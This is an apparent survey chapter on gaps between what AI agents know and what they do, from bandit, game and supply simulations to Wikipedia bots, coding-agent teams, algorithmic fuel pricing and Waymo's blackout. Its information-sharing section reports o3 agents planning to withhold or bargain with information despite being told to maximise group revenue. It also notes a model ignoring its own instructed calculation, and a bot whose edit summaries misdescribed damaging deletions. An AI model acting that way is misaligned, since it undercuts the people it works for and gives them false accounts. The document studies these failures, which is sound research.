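Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can check whether the reasoning is correct and whether the action follows from it. But the text may omit some of what the model has represented, or justify a choice it would have made anyway. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) uses a poker simulator to study whether agents act on their stated reasoning, because this is hard to judge without a reference for correct behaviour.

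Researchers can create such a reference by calculating what an ideal agent would do with the same information. Suppose the first robot's evidence implies a probability of 1/2 that the second robot will be in the short corridor. The short corridor then takes 7 minutes on average, and the long one takes 6. A robot that could see into the short corridor would use it only when it was empty, and would average 5 minutes. If the first robot takes the short corridor, it takes on average 2 minutes longer than the robot that can see, but only 1 minute longer than an ideal robot with the same evidence. The other minute is the value of the information the first robot lacked.

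Even the remaining minute doesn't prove a gap between belief and action. The robot may have misread the evidence and put the probability at 0.2, in which case the short corridor was the right choice given its belief. The comparison therefore requires measuring the robot's belief separately.

### Correct calculations and greedy choices

In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, such as coloured buttons, and sees only the reward of the button it presses. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave such problems to Google's Gemma 2 models. They told the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, to use a standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB). This gives each button a score that includes a bonus for being little tested. A common form is

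score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. After 22 presses, a button with 20 presses and an average of 0.5 scores about 1.06. One with 2 presses and an average of 0.3 scores about 2.06, so UCB presses that one next. Any untried button takes priority over both.

The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them, for 50 presses in each of 64 problems. Schmied and colleagues counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the true top scorer, which happened in 87% of cases. They report that after correct reasoning the model pressed the top button 21% of the time, and that 58% of its choices were greedy, meaning that it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. These two figures seem to be parts of the 87%, and so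 shares of all decisions. If so, the model pressed the top button after 24% of its correct calculations. Either way, it didn't act on its correct calculations more than three quarters of the time.

By these definitions, the greedy choice differs from the top button only when the top button is untried. The gap therefore came mostly from the model's failure to try new buttons. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it came close to UCB's results.

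UCB is also not always the best method over only 50 presses. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma models sometimes lost less reward than UCB did, because UCB uses so many of those presses to explore. A greedy press could therefore be sensible, although it still went against the instructions and the model's own calculation.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on reasoning the models had generated themselves. Both lost less reward afterwards. The smallest model tried more of the buttons and copied the most frequent action in its prompt less often. When the prompt contained few repetitions, its copying rate fell from 70% to 35%. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons increased the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%.

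The researchers conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The smaller models' choices improved, which is consistent with this, but the 87% figure comes from the 27-billion-parameter model, which they didn't train on these problems, so it is unclear how much training would have reduced that model's gap.

### Noticing a problem and responding badly

Unlike the bandit, whose buttons never changed, *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests agents in a simulated business where conditions change and the agent has to infer the change from unreliable signs. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden factors, including demand, the port and the Suez Canal, can each be disrupted. Shipping by sea costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Every order must include a written explanation, and another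 model checks whether it names the current problem.

Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two programs. One ignores the warning signs and simply orders up to a fixed level. The other sees exactly what the agent sees, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list. The agent's score is

skill = (cost of fixed rule − agent's cost) / (cost of fixed rule − cost of ideal program)

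In one run, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the ideal program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the fixed rule, Claude saved $562 and the ideal program saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the agent would have saved money by ignoring every sign.

| Model | Problems noticed | Average skill | Ran out of stock in weeks when it named the problem | Ran out in weeks when it didn't |
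|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models detected problems about equally well, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed greatly. Failure to detect problems therefore can't explain most of the difference in skill.

The shortage rates in the last two columns are a simpler measure, but they can mislead. All four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had correctly named the problem. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severity, since a serious problem is easier to notice and harder to manage. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. And an agent can avoid shortages by spending far too much, as Grok and DeepSeek seem to have done.

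The comparison is fair about observations but not about background knowledge, because the ideal program knows the exact probability that each problem will start, continue or end, while the agents receive only a general description. An agent can also name a problem correctly without knowing what to expect from it. In one run, Claude correctly reported that the port was congested, but it stopped ordering by sea because it counted 104 units in transit as enough. Many of those units were stuck behind the same congestion, and Claude had no stock for four weeks. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, but it could equally be a false belief about when the stock would arrive.

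No other agents take part, and the hidden problems follow a schedule that the agent's orders can't affect. The agent's information about the port can go out of date, but nothing in this world adapts to the agent.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the gap at every move. A model called gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid. It could see the whole grid. Probes estimated its belief about its own position, the key and the door, and another program inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. The gap for a move is then

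belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

Both expectations use the estimated belief. In the corridor example, this is the 1 minute the robot loses by taking the short corridor when it believes the average there is 7 minutes.

Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 after it reasoned. With reasoning, the value of perfect information rose from 0.21 to 0.31, because the probes' estimate of the model's position became less certain. Reasoning seemed to bring the model's moves closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

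These figures rest on a weak estimate of what the model valued. The inferred values predicted only 29% of its moves in new cases before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The researchers also inferred the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the drop in the gap may come from a better estimate rather than better decisions.

Three of the model's moves give more direct evidence. It walked into a wall, yet when asked separately about the same situation, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers present these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

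Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move had usually settled by about halfway through. They recorded 682 changes of preference before that, and only 14 of these came with a switch between right and wrong in any of six reports about the current situation. Correcting an error about where it was seldom caused the model to change its preference.

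### Predicting an opponent without responding

*Theory of mind* usually means the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) divide it in two. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, which they measure by prediction error. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt to that agent, which they measure by regret, here the difference between the best possible reward against that agent and the reward obtained.

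Their first test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same choice. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player that chose at random would have an average regret of 1 per round. The researchers asked models to predict the opponent's next choice and, with a different prompt, to play. They also calculated how well a program would do by always playing the best response to the model's predictions.

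| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost perfectly but played barely better than chance. A robot with the same problem would correctly predict that the second robot was about to enter the short corridor, but would still drive in after it.

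Predicting "rock" after fifty rocks may require little understanding of an opponent, since continuing a repeated pattern is close to what language models learn in pretraining. Choosing paper also requires the model to apply the rules of the game, which the researchers had built into their program. The models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. But the results show that a test of prediction alone can't establish that an agent will respond well to a partner.

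The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the distinction as another form of the knowing-doing gap. *DialToM* (2026) applies it to conversations, with one set of tasks about what has happened so far and another about what should follow.

### From observations to beliefs to actions

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) followed the whole process in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In the simplest games, the model and an opponent each chose A or B in every round. The model saw the payoffs and all past choices but not the opponent's strategy, which was a fixed probability of choosing each action. The other games were a version of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player has a hidden role. In both, separate language-model agents played all the parts.

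The researchers compared probes with the models' own answers to direct questions about facts such as the opponent's strategy or card. The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons. Sobotka and colleagues call the difference between the truth and the agent's belief the *observation-belief gap*. It grew when the model had to combine several inferences. At the start of a game, Llama's beliefs about which type of opponent it faced changed by about the right amount after each observation, but later they changed by less than the evidence justified.

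To measure the belief-action gap, the researchers calculated the best response to the belief that a probe had found in the model. In about 95% of games, this response had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. This percentage is a poor measure of the gap's size, because a model that chose the best action with 99% probability would still count as doing worse than the best response. Llama's average payoff was 34% of the way from that of random play to that of optimal play, while the best response to its decoded belief would have been about 97% of the way.

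Some of this loss does not involve beliefs about another agent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in half of such games one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so a player can choose B without any belief about its opponent. Models also favoured the letter A. They often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B.

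The prompt said that players might adapt their strategies, although the opponent in these games never did. A model could therefore have had a reason to give up points now to try to influence later rounds. The calculation doesn't include this possibility, but it wouldn't explain the preference for A.

Telling a model in its prompt what the probe had found changed its choices considerably but didn't consistently raise its payoffs. Newer models may do better. The researchers could test GPT-5.4 mini only through its stated beliefs and actions. It showed almost no gap between the two in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

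### Whether the probe has found the right belief

The main objection to such experiments is that a probe may read a belief that doesn't guide the agent's action. Suppose the delivery robot's camera records the second robot entering the short corridor, but the route planner isn't connected to the camera. An engineer who found the image in the robot's memory might conclude that the robot had ignored what it knew, when the information had never reached the planner.

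Some of Sobotka and colleagues' own results strengthen this objection. They altered the activations to push a model towards a different belief about its opponent. In the two-action games, its choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In the other games, the effect was sometimes no better than chance. Okcu and colleagues had a similar result in the grid world. They used a probe to read from certain activations how settled the model's choice was, but targeted edits to those activations produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as random edits of equal size. Changing the written reasoning worked much better. When the model's preference was still fairly weak, adding a sentence that endorsed its second choice always made it switch.

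In a control experiment, a simple program that saw only the game's history estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did. The activations may therefore have contained little more about that strategy than a count of the opponent's past choices. This raises a further doubt about the payoff comparison, which relies on the agent's belief about the opponent's strategy. For harder facts, such as the game's equilibrium, the simple program did no better than chance and the probe did much better.

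Sobotka and colleagues reply that their payoff comparison doesn't depend on how the model uses the decoded belief. They didn't alter the activations for that comparison, and showed only that information present when the model chose an action would have supported much better play. They also argue that this information, unlike the image in the robot's camera, was accessible to the model, because every later component that reads these activations begins with a weighted sum, as the probe does. The only remaining step is to compare the expected payoffs of two actions. The same shortfall appears with the beliefs that the models state in words, which require no probe.

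The reply shows that the models left useful information unused, but not that they formed a belief and then disregarded it. Sobotka and colleagues leave open where in the computation the failure occurs. The stated beliefs are better evidence of a belief-action gap, because the model itself gave the answer. But it was answering a separate question, which it may not have considered when choosing an action.

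### Withholding help that costs nothing

An agent can also know what would help its group and not do it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with groups of ten copies of the same model. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public list showed who held each piece. Agents could request and send pieces at no cost, and a sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

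A program that asked for everything it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why the models completed fewer, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system made all the necessary requests and the agents only had to respond. In another, the system answered every request truthfully. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the program's total.

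| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When replies were guaranteed, o3's result rose from 17% to 95%, so its agents could evidently work out what they needed, ask for it and finish their tasks. In the ordinary condition, they were held back because the other agents didn't supply what they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered requests well but did poorly even when every request succeeded.

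Low scores in the middle column may partly reflect trouble handling the number of messages, although Yadav and colleagues regard them as evidence of withholding or delay. In the ordinary condition, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but its result fell from 50% to 17% when the automated system asked on its behalf. That system requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, so automation may not have isolated willingness to help as cleanly as the researchers intended.

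o3's written reasoning supports their interpretation. They found explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it in 39% of o3's private thoughts, and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. However, one o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." This suggests it mistakenly believed that sending a piece meant losing it. An agent with that belief would have lacked a fact about the task, so its behaviour wouldn't clearly show a gap between belief and action.

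Two small changes raised o3's output. An explicit instruction to request, send and submit promptly raised it by 83%. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a completed task, raised it by 191%, to about half of the possible total. The bonus would encourage sharing whether an agent had been indifferent, competitive or confused about the rules, so we can't tell from this result which of these had limited sharing.

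### Whether other agents widen the gap

The experiments with no other agents already show that an agent can fail to act on a correct conclusion when nobody else is involved. Those with other agents differ in what the others did:

| Task | Other agents |
|---|---|
| Choosing tools, bandit problems, ordering stock, grid world | None |
| Rock-paper-scissors | One opponent that always makes the same choice |
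| Two-action games | One opponent with fixed probabilities |
| Poker and The Chameleon | Other language-model agents |
| Sharing information | Nine copies of the same model |

None of these experiments shows that the presence of other agents widens the gap between what an agent believes and what it does. Showing this would require testing the same agent on the same decision with and without other agents, and measuring its beliefs both times. Comparing results across the experiments can't show it either, because the models, tasks and measures all differ.

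The closest attempt is a further condition in the information-sharing study by Yadav and colleagues, though it measured completed tasks rather than beliefs. The researchers hid the other agents' earnings, in case comparing earnings encouraged competition. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 22% for o3, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. The effect of hiding earnings alone is unknown, because the researchers also removed public messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier thoughts.

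An experiment could have a model play the two-action games against another agent in one condition and a random device in the other. The agent and the device would choose A and B with the same probabilities, and the payoffs and history would be identical. If the model's stated beliefs were equally accurate in both conditions but it chose worse responses against the agent, the agent's presence would have widened the gap between what the model knows and what it does.

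Researchers could then have both opponents change strategy halfway through. A model that was slow to update its belief would have out-of-date knowledge, while one that predicted the new strategy correctly but kept playing its old response would have a belief-action gap. Sobotka and colleagues observed weak updating late in their games, which suggests that beliefs may fail first, but their simplest opponents never changed strategy, so the experiment didn't test this.

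## Records of automated agents sharing real systems

Records of ordinary work, such as edit histories and lists of fuel prices, show what agents did but rarely what they knew. Researchers also cannot rerun the same month with one agent missing, whereas in an experiment they can remove an agent's partner or ask the agent what it believes. However, the records cover problems that no experimenter designed, often over many years and thousands of agents.

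### Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia allows approved programs, or bots, to make repetitive edits such as repairing links. The site keeps old versions of its pages, so researchers can detect a *revert*, an edit that returns a page to an earlier version. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times, compared with an average of 3 for people.

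Bots also edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts, so the averages don't show that bots are more prone to conflict. But reverts between two bots tended to go back and forth, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted this as conflict and suggested it arose because the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate.

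Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed this. They collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another from seven language editions, up to the end of 2016. They read discussions, approval requests and edit summaries to find out what the bots had been doing. About 96% of the reverts in articles came from routine maintenance of links.

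One example is a Wikipedia redirect, a page that only sends readers to the main article. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash in its title. A bot named Xqbot updated the redirect to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the page's earlier text, so it counts as one bot reverting another. But the two bots ran the same code, and each edit was correct when the bot made it. Xqbot's edit went out of date because a person changed the title, and DarknessBot repaired the redirect.

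Geiger and Halfaker also found that in 94% of cases in articles, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page. This fits the back-and-forth pattern in the earlier study, which seems to have added up each pair's reverts across all articles. If Xqbot corrects DarknessBot on one page and DarknessBot corrects Xqbot on another, the totals look like a back-and-forth even though neither bot undid the other's correction.

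Their most cautious estimate is that at most 4% of the reverts in articles were conflicts. Stricter criteria reduce this to about 0.5%, or 3,007 of 561,936 reverts. These criteria count only cases where the same two bots had more than one revert on a page and each revert came less than 180 days after the edit, and they exclude recognised kinds of routine work. They would miss a bot that wrongly removed another's useful work once and was not reverted in turn, so 0.5% is not an upper limit on the harm.

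### Three conflicts with different causes

The few real conflicts had different causes. One began in August 2009, when editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to use the console's full name. An administrator instructed a bot called Cydebot to move the pages, but forgot to remove a redirect that marked the shorter name as correct. Another bot, RussBot, followed that redirect and moved the pages back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot was using out-of-date information, which had been correct until the editors chose the new name. RussBot's developer noticed the problem and removed the redirect.

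In another case, Mathbot maintained lists of mathematicians and wrote each link in a needlessly long form. FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012. The bots' fixed rules were incompatible from the start, so the conflict didn't come from out-of-date information. FrescoBot's knowledge was correct, but Mathbot blocked it from having a lasting effect. Both forms of the link look the same to a reader, which may be why nobody intervened for so long.

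The most intense exchange was in July 2016, when two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II deleted it again. CyberBot II would have damaged the pages even if AnomieBOT hadn't been running, so this wasn't the kind of interference that Xia and colleagues measured. CyberBot II's edit summaries still described the deletions as rescued sources, so a researcher relying only on the summaries would have misclassified them.

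None of these bots learned. Their programs changed only when a developer edited them, and most of the changes they had to deal with came from people. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that bots maintaining links between language editions largely account for their results. The researchers believe this conflict ended after 2013, when Wikidata, a central database, began storing those links and individual articles no longer needed their own copies.

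### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Developers' accounts of coding agents usually explain the cause of a problem in more detail, but most cover a single project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The main goal was for it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

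Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and then merged its changes into a shared version. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second agent choose a different one. They had no other way to communicate. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

Having agents claim tasks worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. It evidently didn't help with compiling the kernel, which was a single large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one.

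Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files. Each agent compiled a random selection of the remaining files with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in those files, and if it didn't, the agent could narrow the search by compiling some of them with GCC instead.

Suppose the new compiler mishandles ten files, and each agent uses it for a random tenth of the kernel's files. Each agent then encounters one fault on average, and any two agents have only about a 10% chance of sharing a fault. The agents can therefore work on different bugs without discussing who should do what. The method is worse at finding faults that appear only when the new compiler handles two particular files together, because an agent's selection includes both files only 1% of the time. Carlini needed another technique to find such pairs.

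After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in computing charges, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor. The interference delayed the work but didn't prevent it. We can't tell by how much, because Carlini doesn't report a run with a single agent.

Some setbacks were not due to teamwork. Late in the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, but a single agent working on a program of that size might have had the same trouble. Stricter automatic testing helped. Carlini thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do.

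Claiming work can also cause delays. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran hundreds of agents on one project for weeks. According to a summary by ZenML, Cursor first let the agents coordinate as equals, but this failed because locks became a bottleneck and the agents avoided risky work. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes the replacement, in which some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Cursor says the system works but is far from optimal, and still needs periodic fresh starts to stop agents from drifting off course.

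These accounts come from developers whose systems got impressive results. Developers whose agents made no progress have less reason to publish, so the accounts can show how interference happens but not how often it ruins a project.

### Merge conflicts in public projects

Researchers can use public code repositories to count at least one kind of clash. GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, keeps a record of pull requests, and researchers can replay a merge to see whether Git reports a conflict. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) merged each of 107,026 pull requests from five coding agents with the version of the project it was meant to join. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) instead merged pairs of agents' pull requests that had been open at the same time, taking one pair from each repository.

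| Study | What the researchers merged | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 107,026 unmerged pull requests, each with its project | 27.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 601 pairs from the same coding product | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | 115 pairs from different coding products | 41.7% |

The 27.7% figure excludes pull requests that developers had already merged. Removing these reduced the researchers' collection from 932,791 pull requests to 142,652. The 29,609 conflicts they found amount to about 3% of the original collection. Neither percentage is the true conflict rate for all agents' work, because people or agents may have resolved conflicts before merging, and Git doesn't record that.

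A conflict with the project also doesn't show that another agent was responsible, since a person may have made the competing change. The conflict may not even be the reason the pull request failed. If nobody reviews an open pull request for months, the project keeps changing and a conflict becomes more likely, so neglect can cause the conflict. Ogenrwot and Businge have no comparable figures for pull requests written by people. They cite an older study of Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that study counted merges of all kinds.

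Larger changes conflicted more often. The conflict rate was about 10% for pull requests that changed around 2 lines and nearly 30% for those that changed around 25. This may be because longer patches are more likely to overlap with someone else's, or because they stay open for longer.

Xu and colleagues' pairs are more direct evidence of how agents affect each other, because agents wrote both changes. In 27% of the conflicts Git reported, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted or renamed, and in 15% both had created the same file with different contents. Pairs from different products conflicted at twice the rate of pairs from a single product, but this doesn't prove that mixing products causes conflicts. Only 122 of the 2,807 repositories had mixed-product pairs, and those projects may have been busier or harder to divide. The data end in July 2025, so they predate the current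 generation of coding agents.

Xu and colleagues' rates are a lower bound on the number of clashes, because patches that merge cleanly can still fail together. They are not necessarily a lower bound on the harm from uncoordinated work, as Xu and colleagues call them, because many text conflicts are easy to resolve and do no lasting damage. Xia and colleagues found interference only once in 834 runs, but their sample of reviewed pull requests was biased towards compatible changes. The unmerged pull requests in Ogenrwot and Businge's study are biased towards changes that ran into trouble.

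### Correct fixes that arrived too late

Merge conflicts are rarely the recorded reason for rejecting an agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests written with an agent. Developers rejected 92 of them, only one because of a merge conflict.

Duplicated work was much more common. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 142 of 600 rejected pull requests repeated a change that already existed in another pull request. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) looked only at attempts to fix problems. The most frequent reason for failure was that another pull request had already resolved the problem, which happened in 72 of 326 cases (22%).

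An agent's fix may be correct in such a case, even though its belief that the problem still needed fixing had gone out of date. The project still achieved its goal through someone else's fix, so the loss was the wasted work. But if the other fix was already there when the agent started, the agent's belief was false from the beginning. Telling which happened would require knowing when each agent last checked the project, and a pull request doesn't normally record that.

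Some duplicates may be deliberate, because a developer can ask for several attempts and keep the best. Two attempts at the same task would probably conflict if merged, so such duplicates could account for part of the conflict rate that Xu and colleagues found.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no observable explanation for 117 of 353 rejected pull requests, many of which developers had closed without comment. Another 110 were rejected for reasons other than a failure by the agent, such as duplication, inactivity or being a test submission.

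### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, sellers' algorithms kept prices high because they made the same errors at the same time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for an effect of pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations. The public price data came from a government body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

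Companies rarely disclose how they set prices, and no public record showed which stations used the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, therefore inferred adoption from *structural breaks*, which are sudden and lasting changes in a station's pricing behaviour. For example, a station that had changed its price four times a day for years might begin changing it ten times a day. Most of the breaks they found occurred around the time the software became widely available, which trade publications suggested was 2017.

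Stations don't adopt software at random, so comparing them before and after adoption would not isolate the software's effect. A station that expected a profitable year might be more willing to pay for new software, and its profits might have risen without it. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by the headquarters of each station's brand. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its decision should depend less on conditions at any one of them. The method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as the brand's general pricing strategy.

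The main outcome was the station's margin, the difference between what it charges for fuel and what the fuel costs it. A 2020 working-paper version by Assad and colleagues gives these estimates:

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Station with no local competitor | No increase |
| Stations with local competitors | 9% increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% increase |

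If a station earns 8 cents a litre above its costs, a 28% increase in that margin adds a little over 2 cents to the price of a litre.

The increase in margins probably came from a change in how stations competed, because stations without competitors (the first row) saw no increase. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, it should have helped those stations too. A change in the price of crude oil couldn't easily explain the pattern either, because it would affect all four kinds of market.

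This is consistent with the simulations, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. The stations' algorithms may have had stale estimates of what a low price would earn, or they may have learned to punish price cuts. They may also have followed each other's prices so quickly that cutting a price no longer won customers. Any of these could produce the same margins. Telling them apart would require the software's internal estimates, or an experiment in which one station cuts its price at random times to see how the other responds.

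The method of inferring adoption adds further uncertainty. If one station installs the software and its competitor, still setting prices by hand, starts reacting more often, the competitor's behaviour might also show a break, and the researchers would then count both as adopters. Clark and Ershov cautiously conclude that the evidence indicates adoption "may have softened competition".

No station's goal failed here, since the cost fell on drivers.

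### Driverless taxis in a blackout

Agents can also get in each other's way when none of them has changed its policy. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car occasionally asks a remote employee to confirm its choice before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some had to wait, which added to the congestion.

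Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5, so a car gets an answer almost immediately. During a blackout, the cars send 20 a minute. The queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 requests are waiting. A car that asks then will wait 30 minutes. Asking when unsure is a good rule for a car as long as few others are asking, so a test with one car and one dark signal would not reveal the problem.

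Each waiting car may have had the knowledge it needed to cross, but it could not use it because other cars had taken up the staff time it needed first. Its policy also depended on the assumption that an answer would arrive quickly, which was no longer true. Correcting that assumption would help only if the car had a better option than waiting, such as pulling over.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis also physically blocked others, so staff might need to free them in a particular order. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A's request first achieves nothing. The commentary suggests that this is hard to handle when the company treats each car as independent.

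The scale of the disruption has other explanations. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This is compatible with Waymo's account, because a company that saw a backlog forming could have taken cars off the road sooner. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks. Cars that had lost their connection would have been stuck even if staff had been free to help them.

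Waymo's logs could separate these causes. Requests would have reached the staff and then waited for an answer if a backlog was to blame, whereas many would never have arrived if the phone networks were. Waymo's public account omits how many cars asked for help, how long they waited and how many got stuck, so the 7,000 successful crossings can't be turned into a failure rate.

Waymo reduced demand for the shared service in two ways. It told its cars to pull over during the blackout and then returned them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It later announced a software update to give every car more information about regional power cuts. If that update made each car ask for help a third as often, the 20 requests a minute in the example would fall below 7, and the same staff could answer them without the queue growing.
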